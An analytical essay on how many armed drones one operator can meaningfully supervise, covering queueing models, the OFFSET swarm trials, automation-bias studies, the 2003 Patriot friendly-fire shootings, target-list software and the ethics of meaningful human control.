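Pooling two operators on one shared queue from 20 drones cuts the average wait from 40 seconds to 16, though the ratio is still 1:10. Bush, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, applied this kind of analysis to pooled drone crews because the US Air Force was getting many more drones without many more people. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes similar work on one operator with a mix of air, surface and underwater vehicles. The drawback of pooling is that the operator who answers a request may know nothing about that stretch of road and may never have seen the truck before.

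Better target-detection software lengthens the operator's queue. If it detects twice as many possible targets, it sends twice as many requests, so in this example one person can serve half as many drones.

### The estimate of five

The best-known laboratory estimate of the limit is about five armed drones. It comes from *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007), and *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) explains how it was produced. The researchers had people run a simulated attack on air defences and fed the results into an optimisation model, which added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Costs were lowest with two to four drones per person, and performance got significantly worse beyond about five.

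Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also compared the estimate with earlier simulations. One person managed a single drone when navigating it and running its camera manually, two with an autopilot, and four or five when software proposed actions for the person to approve. The number rose to eight or 12 only when the machines did nearly everything else on their own. The 12 were Tomahawk missiles, which fly themselves and need a human only to decide where to send them. The eight were small munitions that found targets and divided the work among themselves, which no real weapon could do at the time.

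In most of these studies, an expert observer judged whether the operator was coping, so the numbers are rough. In all of them, the limit depended on how much control the operator handed over to the drones.

In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recalls a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles "even with perfect autonomous systems". He adds that 100 is possible today. If he means the simulation estimate above, he has misremembered it, because the software in that simulation only offered options or asked for approval. The 2007 estimate assumed that a person dealt with each target, which an operator supervising 100 drones today does not do.

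### One commander and a hundred robots

The claim that one operator can supervise 100 drones rests largely on OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built swarms of small flying and wheeled robots and tested them in mock towns on army training grounds. The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

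*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the Raytheon team's commanders and concluded that one person can. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. The team wrote a plan before the mission, and the commander started its phases one by one. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software choose which robots to send. The robots found their own routes and avoided obstacles. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play.

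The researchers measured operator workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds. The maximum was about 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores over 12 shifts, 377, or about 3 percent, were overload.

That average includes periods of overload. Overload scores were most numerous on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 scores (16 percent) were overload. Robots blocked each other at the launch site, and the commander had to work out which had finished their task and which the simulated enemy had knocked out. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. Adams told her university that the commanders crossed the threshold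 "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time".

A few minutes is tolerable for surveying a building. In the approval example, ten drones would send the operator about seven requests in 3 minutes 35 seconds, and a hundred would send about seventy.

Workload also seemed to depend at least as much on things going wrong, and people trying to fix them, as on the number of robots. The second-largest count of overload scores came the next day, in a shift with strong wind when the radio network kept failing for the first hour and a half and nothing flew at first. The highest share of overload scores for a whole shift, about 9 percent, came when the team was running simulated robots in a hotel conference room because of rain.

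There are good reasons to be cautious about the 3 percent figure. The study had only two commanders, and both had helped to build the system. Hamell and Walker work for SIFT, a company on the team that built it, and Adams's university was also on that team. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an older model instead of measuring visual workload. That is the most relevant measure for someone who has to judge pictures. However, the algorithm may have overestimated workload, because stress raises the heart rate, which probably pushed some scores up. The commanders also rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did.

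Far fewer than 100 robots were active at any one moment, because batteries ran down and the simulated enemy knocked robots out. On 16 November the commander started with 91 real robots and sent out 74 different ones in the first 35 minutes, many several times. Later the team added 30 simulated robots, and he sent out 103.

Taranta and colleagues, all employees of Northrop Grumman, which maintains the software, report a higher number for the same exercise. They say that one person controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, and claim a ratio of more than 1:150. They explain that when one person commands each robot separately and the robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster if the robots must cooperate closely. When two robots push a box by its corners, for example, the operator must constantly correct one and then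 the other. Swarm software takes over that coordination, so one order moves a whole group.

Giving an order to a group of robots takes the same attention whether the group has five or fifty. Approving strikes takes more attention as possible targets increase, because an operator has to look at each one. The OFFSET trials tested group orders but not strike approval. The organisers had marked enemies, civilians and explosives with printed codes, which the robots' cameras read and looked up in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a soldier. A robot then "neutralised" an enemy over a Bluetooth connection.

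The trials also show how much a centrally controlled swarm depends on its network. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, compare swarms that take orders from one central point with swarms whose members coordinate among themselves. They conclude that central control makes human oversight much easier, while decentralised control makes it virtually impossible for a person to take part in individual decisions. Their ratings are based on a literature review, not measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. The Raytheon team used a central design and was left without a swarm when its network failed on 17 November. Heavy jamming at the front would cause such failures far more often. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend backup command posts and mesh networks.

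### When the swarm changes size

In combat, the number of drones on an operator's screen changes as some are shot down and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how these changes affect a person, using 34 volunteers recruited online. Each watched a series of seven-second clips in which a flock of 4 to 24 coloured dots, representing drones, crossed a map. One dot vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteer had to say which of four colours it had been and rate the effort from 1 to 7.

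Changing the flock by two drones at a time hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect how hard the task felt. A flock of a given size tended to feel as easy or easier after a slightly smaller one, and as hard or harder after a slightly larger one, as if the earlier effort lingered. With jumps of eight or more, the effect on perceived difficulty faded, but accuracy dropped after an increase and improved after a decrease. Several volunteers described the big increases as stressful.

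Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a shock that resets the mind, and say it supports their hypothesis about large jumps. But in one place they state that hypothesis as larger jumps moving workload further from normal, and the workload ratings moved closer to normal instead. The accuracy result is more relevant to a battlefield. It is some evidence that a supervisor who suddenly goes from eight drones to 16 will miss more for a while than someone who had 16 all along. It is hard to tell how much more from a test of people spotting vanished dots, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring. They expect operators mainly to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

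### What nobody measured

Waiting time, cost, heart rate and the ability to name the colour of a missing dot help show whether an operator can keep up, but not whether he is right to approve a strike. In the Cummings and Mitchell simulation the drones arrived with a list of targets, and in OFFSET codes identified the enemy, so an operator could do very well in either and still be bad at telling a military truck from a farmer's.

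Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by R. D. Dunlap in which an operator accepted or rejected attack plans proposed by four, six or eight simulated combat drones. The plans were usually correct, so operators got used to accepting them, and with more automation they attacked more things that were not targets. Dunlap settled on four drones per operator. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough is called automation bias, and it means that an operator can clear the queue on time by no longer checking the plans properly.

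A measured ratio such as 1:100 is best read as showing only how many robots one person can keep busy. The evidence suggests that one person can judge every strike only with fewer than ten robots, at least when targets are frequent, but nobody seems to have measured this with modern drones and real footage.

### The manpower argument

Armies want higher ratios mainly because they are short of people. Richard Drake makes the case in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026). Training one operator for a conventional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, he writes, which becomes a burden when an army has to train thousands. The enemy adapts, so drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks, and each change can mean more training. If one person could supervise a group of drones, an army would need fewer operators near the front, and they would give off fewer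 radio signals for the enemy to trace. The drones could also divide the work, with one finding the target, another confirming it, a third striking, and a fourth jamming or acting as a decoy.

In Drake's scheme a human still authorises the attacks, but Drake doesn't estimate how many one person could authorise in an hour. This is the weak point of his argument, because the software he describes saves time on flying and navigation but not on judgement. RUSI lists him as a guest contributor and names no employer, so readers can't tell whether he has a commercial interest in the software he recommends armies buy.

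The pilot shortage is real, but the size of the drone fleet is a poor measure of it. Zelensky's 10 million drones for 2026 need far fewer than 10 million pilots, because each pilot uses many drones. Ukraine trained 5,000 people last year, according to Tollast. If each of them used five or six drones a day, they would use 10 million in a year, without counting the pilots Ukraine already had, though few could keep that up every day. A higher ratio of drones to operators helps most when an army needs many drones in the air at once, for example to swamp a defence or meet a large assault.

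*Budućnost ratovanja* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, describes Fedorov's vision of drone swarms, each controlled by one person, so that 1,000 operators could run 100,000 or more FPV drones at a time and stop any attack. The operators would then launch tens of thousands of heavier drones to destroy the attacker's infrastructure. The newspaper does not quote him directly on these numbers, though it does quote him calling autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons.

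At a ratio of 1:100, an operator may not have time to approve each strike individually. If each drone finds just one possible target and each review takes 20 seconds, the operator needs 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The small aircraft in the OFFSET trials flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. In 20 minutes, he could approve at most 60 strikes, without pausing or checking any target twice. He would have to launch the drones in waves or approve whole groups of targets at once, or many of the drones would attack without his approval.

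### Ratios in use and ratios on paper

Ratios that armies use at present are much lower than the ones they talk about.

| Arrangement | People to drones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predator or Shadow drone, US forces, 2007 | 2:1 | In service, flight crew only |
| FPV drone, Ukraine | 1:1 | In service, pilot only |
| Lasar's Group bombers, Ukraine, 2026 | 1:5 | Reported in use |
| US Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 2:50 | Research flight |
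| Northrop Grumman's OFFSET swarm, 2021 | 1:174 | Field trial, coded targets |
| Vision attributed to Fedorov | 1:100 | Plan |

The Ukrainian case is the most important because it comes from a war. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (August 2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies bomber drones, puts one operator in charge of a raid of five to save manpower. The 2007 simulation also produced the number five, probably by coincidence. A bomber raid can go to positions picked hours earlier, leaving the operator few new decisions on the way. How much control he keeps depends on whether he looks at each position again before the bombs fall.

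Such raids seem to be the exception. Tollast writes that forces have demonstrated swarms in live-fire trials but have not used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. By "swarm" he means one operator controlling several drones, not drones that coordinate themselves. A Ukrainian specialist told him that a true combat swarm was "the holy grail".

Britain has so far mostly announced its intention to field drone swarms. Its Defence Investment Plan promises "AI-enabled swarms", and Tollast counts several hundred trained tactical drone operators in the British Army, probably less than half a percent of the force. He thinks it is too narrow to look only at swarms of small attack quadcopters, and gives the example of long-range strikes, in which one team or even one person uses a planning app to direct tens of fixed-wing drones. A high ratio of drones to operators suits these strikes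 because the targets are fixed and the decisions come before launch, but they also provide the least evidence about whether one person could supervise a hundred drones hunting for trucks.

American experiments go back further. Tollast mentions that researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015. Taranta and colleagues, apparently describing the same work, say a team of two did it. Headlines often confuse one ground station with one operator. In late 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones in a demonstration. More recently, a ground robot launched 20 drones as part of a project on clearing mines from a distance.

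Pictures of hundreds of Chinese drones in formation are poor evidence of how many drones one operator can supervise. Tollast writes that some visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan come from light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed. One person can start any number of drones that fly a fixed pattern.

### The rest of the crew

A ratio of one operator to five drones leaves out the support crew. RUSI makes this point about the claim that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are less than 5 percent of the army, because each operator is supported by drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. Older and larger drones need many more people. Drake gives 150 to 200 for each drone, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, so removing one pilot would cut the total by less than 1 percent.

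With small drones the saving in people is larger, but still smaller than the ratio suggests. If each FPV pilot works with four others, say a driver, a radio specialist, someone who fits the explosives and someone who repairs the drones, then five teams need 25 people to keep five drones in the air. If one pilot supervises all five drones and the other roles stay the same, the total falls to 21, so moving from a ratio of 1:1 to 1:5 saves 16 percent of the people. The army can save more by merging the teams so that all five drones share one driver and one workshop, but then the drones leave from one place, which makes them easier for the enemy to hit. Drake counts being able to spread out among the advantages of the one-to-many model, so an army would have to balance that against using fewer people.

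OFFSET also had a large support crew. Spotters watched the robots for safety, one person ran the system that passed the commander's orders to the vehicles, and another relayed messages by walkie-talkie. The off-duty commander often helped lay out the robots before a shift. Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" aircraft that the simulated enemy had knocked out. To keep 81 aircraft flying on 15-minute batteries, a ground crew would have to change 324 batteries an hour. One-way attack drones don't come back for a new battery, but each needs an explosive charge and a crew to launch it.

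The planners are the easiest to forget. Tollast recalls that early MIT experiments with small groups of drones in 2006 took weeks to plan. The OFFSET commander could start a whole phase of a mission with one gesture because colleagues had already worked out which buildings to search, in what order, and how to keep the robots from colliding, and had tested the plan in a simulator. In an armed swarm, planners would also choose the roads, the hours and the kinds of target. Those are the decisions left to humans when the operator has no time to look at each truck.

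## What an operator's approval is worth

In most of the arrangements described so far, a person approves the strike. The value of that approval depends on what the person knew when giving it and whether refusing would have stopped the strike.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It argued that people must have real influence over each individual attack, not just be present somewhere in the process. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him.

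Philosophers have since tried to say what makes control meaningful. The most influential attempt comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, who set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: someone can trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, and that person understands what it can do.

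A commander may want to destroy military trucks without killing civilians. If a car pulls up beside a truck and the drone attacks anyway, tracking fails because the drone's behaviour no longer follows the commander's reasons. If the software tends to mistake ambulances for trucks at dusk, and nobody who sent the drone knew this, tracing fails too, because whoever signed the order did not understand the weapon.

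Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. A drone that reliably turned away from civilian cars might meet both without an operator, while an operator who approves strikes blindly meets neither. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that the purpose of the term is to prevent responsibility gaps, cases in which no person is responsible for what a machine did. That is a good reason to want the two conditions, but a brigade can't use them to work out how many seconds an operator needs.

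The US military's directive on autonomous weapons instead calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Control suggests that someone can still direct the weapon while it acts, whereas a commander can finish exercising judgement before launch. "Appropriate" also lets the amount of judgement vary with the weapon and the situation. This suits a warship's air defences, where nobody has time to approve each shot, but it also lets an army say that there was enough human judgement over a drone with no link to its operator.

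Both adjectives leave the required human control undefined. American air defenders have had a similar problem for decades. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, writes that their systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, people considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

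### Four questions about one approval

An investigator could learn more about a single approval by asking what the operator could see, how long he had to decide, whether he could refuse, and whether a refusal would have changed the outcome. The table applies these four questions to three ways of running an attack. The times for ten drones come from the earlier example of an operator with a queue of requests.

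| | One pilot, one drone | One operator, ten drones | Target list made by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he can see | Live video that gets sharper on the way in | The picture the software sends him | A file with a location, images and perhaps a score |
| How long he has | The whole approach | About 20 seconds, after an average wait of 40 | Whatever the staff and the schedule allow |
| Whether he can refuse | Yes, until impact | Yes, if he gets to the request in time | Yes, though orders or habit may make it rare |
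| Whether refusal changes the outcome | Yes | Only if the drone waits for his answer | Yes, until someone puts the target back on the list |

The answers to all four questions are good for a pilot with one drone and a working link. He may still use that control badly, as the Russian strikes on petrol stations with cable-guided drones show.

With ten drones, the most important design choice is whether a drone that gets no answer holds fire or attacks. If it attacks after 30 seconds without a veto, as in the most automated version of the Cummings and Mitchell simulation, about 60 percent of requests in the queueing example would time out, and those attacks would go ahead before the operator had finished looking.

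The officer with a target list may have plenty of time, but he knows only what the software has put in the file. If a family moved into the house yesterday and no sensor detected it, the file won't show it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, says in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that the human who is supposed to oversee such a system comes to depend on information from a black box, and that killing becomes "a form of workflow management". Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" that reduces the responsibility people feel. Approving a target is also easier to justify than refusing one, because the officer can cite what the software showed him.

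### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice too readily, could make a well-designed approval worthless. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing taper and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

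After answering, participants usually got advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answers. Among people who got the AI's advice, those with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a middling background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it most.

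The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest, and changed answers are not quite a measure of bias because they include cases where people took good advice. The participants also did barely better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers, or 53 percent, and someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer his own answer to the machine's.

A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested a group closer to the people who will do the job. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test as in the earlier survey. Their results were compared with those of 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to get the answer right, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared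 with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

Those percentages understate automation bias because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the ones where the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Even these figures understate the effect, because there were only two possible answers and wrong advice could mislead only people who had first chosen the right one. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent. If they did about as well in the real rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly one correct answer in ten among cadets and one in three among civilians.

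Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and infer that people distrust machines more often than they trust them too much. This finding looks shaky. They write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test included AI advice, so there were about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept his own would count as having rejected correct advice.

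The lower error rate among cadets is better supported, and it is encouraging for armies. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible response. It is unclear whether West Point taught them this. They started out better at the task, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

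It is harder to say what either study implies for an operator in a dugout. The participants were not tired, no lives were at stake, and the advice was wrong about half the time. Real targeting software would have to be right far more often for an army to buy it, and that higher accuracy may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review reporting that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Their test also leaves out errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm.

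Too little trust in an automated system can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and fired.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented case of automation bias in combat is that of Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, during the invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft,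 a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen.

The Tornado came first, on 22 March 2003. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The criteria for that classification were too loose. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had also failed and that no single cause was to blame.

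This approval did better on the four questions than many that drone operators give today. The crew had a minute to decide, they could refuse, and refusing would have saved two lives. Even a delay might have saved them, since the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the screen showed the wrong label, and the crew had learned not to doubt its labels.

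Commanders then tried to restore a human check by ordering the launchers into standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

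Here a person did make the decision that released the weapon, but he either didn't know or didn't remember what his words would do. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing leads back to a man who did not, at that moment, understand the system he was controlling. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not called off the shot after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, and that the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do.

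Hawley's 2007 report traces the bias mostly to decisions that other people had made years earlier. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without asking whether people could do it. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training relied on rote drills and did not cover this. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

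Crews also could not see from inside their cabins how far friendly flights outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the computer had mistaken just one flight in 4,600 for a missile, it would have raised as many false alarms as true ones. The actual rate was lower, at two shootings in 41,000 flights, but two of the 11 engagements were still mistakes. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British, so if Patriot could not tell planes from missiles, it needed much stricter rules on when to fire. Such rules might have done more to prevent these mistakes than a more alert crew.

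The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is more pessimistic. He argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right second, and that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". The Army changed its procedures and taught crews to question the computer, but more than a decade after the shootings, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. Hawley's warning is relevant to any proposal to give a drone operator ten aircraft after three weeks of training.

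### Target lists and the campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began a large air and naval campaign against Iran. Its forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An opinion article in Fair Observer says that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and "reportedly" carried out 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days. The article names no source for the 13,000, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

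If it is right, the average was about 340 strikes a day. That count alone doesn't show that there were too many to check. Five officers working ten-hour shifts could give each strike a little under nine minutes, twenty could give it 35 minutes, and two hundred could give it nearly six hours. One target may also take several strikes but only one review. The first day may not be typical, because a country that chooses when to start a war can spend months checking its opening targets, but it can't do that for mobile launchers that turn up in the third week.

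The number of people checking targets therefore matters more than the number of strikes, and it seems to be falling. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. At the same pace of strikes, that leaves about a hundredth of the working hours for each target. Much of the lost time was probably spent passing information from desk to desk, and losing that does no harm, but some of it may have been spent doubting whether a target was right. The public accounts of the Iran campaign can't settle this because they don't include how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent, or how many targets they turned down.

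Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to approve each name. *Human vs. Machine*, published in The Cipher Brief, still names Gaza as a place where "rubber-stamping" has already happened. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the claim about seconds was likely incorrect. They believe the strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, slower approvals might not have saved many people, because an officer who checks each file against a loose standard will pass every file that meets it.

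Ukraine's comparable system, Avengers, can pick out up to 12,000 Russian vehicles, weapons and other assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. Humans still validate the targets and decide which to use ammunition on, and presumably many people share the work. The article advises armies to treat an approval rate near 100 percent as a warning sign.

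This is good advice, though a high rate can also mean that the software is good. Suppose it gets ten targets in every hundred wrong, and an officer approves 98. He refused only two, so at least eight wrong targets got past him even if both refusals were correct. In general:

share of errors caught ≤ refusal rate / error rate

Here that is 2/10, or at most 20 percent. If the software got only one target in a hundred wrong, the same officer could have caught every mistake. An army therefore has to know the software's error rate before it can know what its officers' approvals are worth. It could check what it hit, or add known false targets to the list and count how many the officers refuse, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons.

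### When approval costs lives

During a mass drone attack, it may not be worth waiting for an operator to decide carefully whether to refuse a strike, as the discussion so far has assumed. Russia sends large numbers of attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and each one that gets through can kill people. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that detects and destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. According to the article, requiring approval can cause more civilian and military deaths than letting the system act within fractions of a second, under rules set beforehand and with a human supervising.

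That account of Octopus comes from an opinion piece, and Ukraine's defence ministry describes other new interceptors differently, with an operator picking the target and ordering the attack. But the argument doesn't depend on Octopus. Suppose 40 drones fly at 50 metres per second towards a power station, and radar detects them 15 km away, 300 seconds before they arrive. If an interceptor needs 180 seconds to reach its target, the operator has 120 seconds for approvals. At 20 seconds each, he can approve six, leaving 34 drones unopposed. If he needs only five seconds each, because he judges only a track on a radar screen, he can approve 24, leaving 16 unopposed.

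Approval is possible at the slower speed, where seven operators could handle all 40. But those seven would have to sit ready every night for an attack that may last two minutes, and Ukraine is short of people. One person could instead open fire on the whole wave and stop the firing if something looks wrong.

Against ballistic missiles the case is stronger still. Hawley, hardly a friend of automatic mode, accepts that shooting them down is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step. Slides from a 2004 course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), put the flight time of one Iraqi missile at three to four minutes. They also compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands, while firing at a friendly aircraft kills fewer than ten. Taking 1,000 and 10 as the numbers, and p as the probability that the alarm is real, it makes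 sense to fire whenever

p > 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1 percent.

Patriot's alarms in 2003 were far more accurate than that, since nine of the 11 targets were real missiles. By this reasoning, the crews were right to fire every time, even at the Tornado.

Few people will be comfortable with that result, and it has two weak points. A death toll in the thousands assumes something like a chemical warhead landing on a crowd, and no Iraqi missile did that in 2003. The calculation also considers only firing or not firing, but the crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited a few seconds and looked again. An operator's approval is useful mostly because he can wait. If waiting tells him nothing new, or there is no time for it, his approval adds little.

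The aftermath of the second Patriot shooting is probably the best real-world evidence for the defenders' argument. The Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there was often too little time to get it before a ballistic missile landed, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The units did not fire again in the invasion, and by luck no more missiles came.

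### Shooting at drones and shooting at people

The argument for Octopus doesn't carry over to drones that hunt trucks, because the worse mistake for an interceptor is holding back, while for these drones it is attacking. An interceptor that wrongly attacks usually destroys a machine, but people on the ground may die if it wrongly holds back. A drone over a supply road may kill a farmer if it wrongly attacks, whereas a truck that gets away can be attacked the next day. Slowing down is therefore dangerous when intercepting but does fairly little harm when hunting trucks, at least to the attacking army. That army's soldiers may still be harmed because a truck got through, so commanders will be tempted to borrow the defensive argument.

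Judging the target is also easier when it is an attack drone, which can't surrender, be wounded or return to civilian life, so the operator has far fewer things to get wrong. The purpose of a fixed-wing drone heading for a city at night with no flight plan is fairly clear, while an operator can tell almost nothing about a man's intentions from seeing him walk along a road in the kill zone.

The Cipher Brief article proposes letting supervised machines handle fast, high-volume defence and keeping human approval for slower decisions with higher stakes. This is a sensible split, but whether anybody could be inside or near the target is a better test than whether the weapon is defensive. Patriot is a defensive weapon, and it killed three allied airmen. The automated sentry guns that Computer Weekly mentions on South Korea's side of the border with the North are also defensive, and their purpose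 is to shoot people.

Even interceptors don't always pass that test. Wreckage falls on the people who live below, and air defenders still mistake crewed aircraft for missiles. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, a US Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both pilots ejected safely. An interceptor that attacks without approval is much easier to justify if its own side keeps crewed aircraft out of the area while it is searching for targets, and somebody has to order that before launch.

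## Limits of place and time on what a drone may attack

An air-defence commander can protect friendly aircraft by ordering them out of an area before he lets interceptors attack on their own. Some military thinkers want to set similar limits before launch for drones that hunt targets on the ground. If nobody can look at each truck, people should at least decide where and during which hours a drone may attack, and how much it may do there without human approval. Humans would keep the first two of the five decisions in an attack, and they would have to make them far more carefully because software would make the rest.

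### Choosing the rules before the attack

Weapons that find their own targets within an area chosen by a person have existed for more than 80 years. The American think tank CNAS (2021) gives the example of the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that Allied aircraft began dropping on German submarines in May 1943. It detected submarines with underwater microphones and steered towards the sound. The aircrew chose where to drop it, and that was probably enough human judgement, because little else under the Atlantic sounded like a submarine.

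The modern example is the Aegis air-defence system, which is installed on nearly all of the US Navy's major surface warships, according to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey calls the captain's choice of firing rules "program selection". By a program, he means all the instructions a weapon has been given before it fires: which kinds of target it may attack, which rules it applies, and how much it may do on its own. The captain can choose a program without hurry, and the choice leaves a record.

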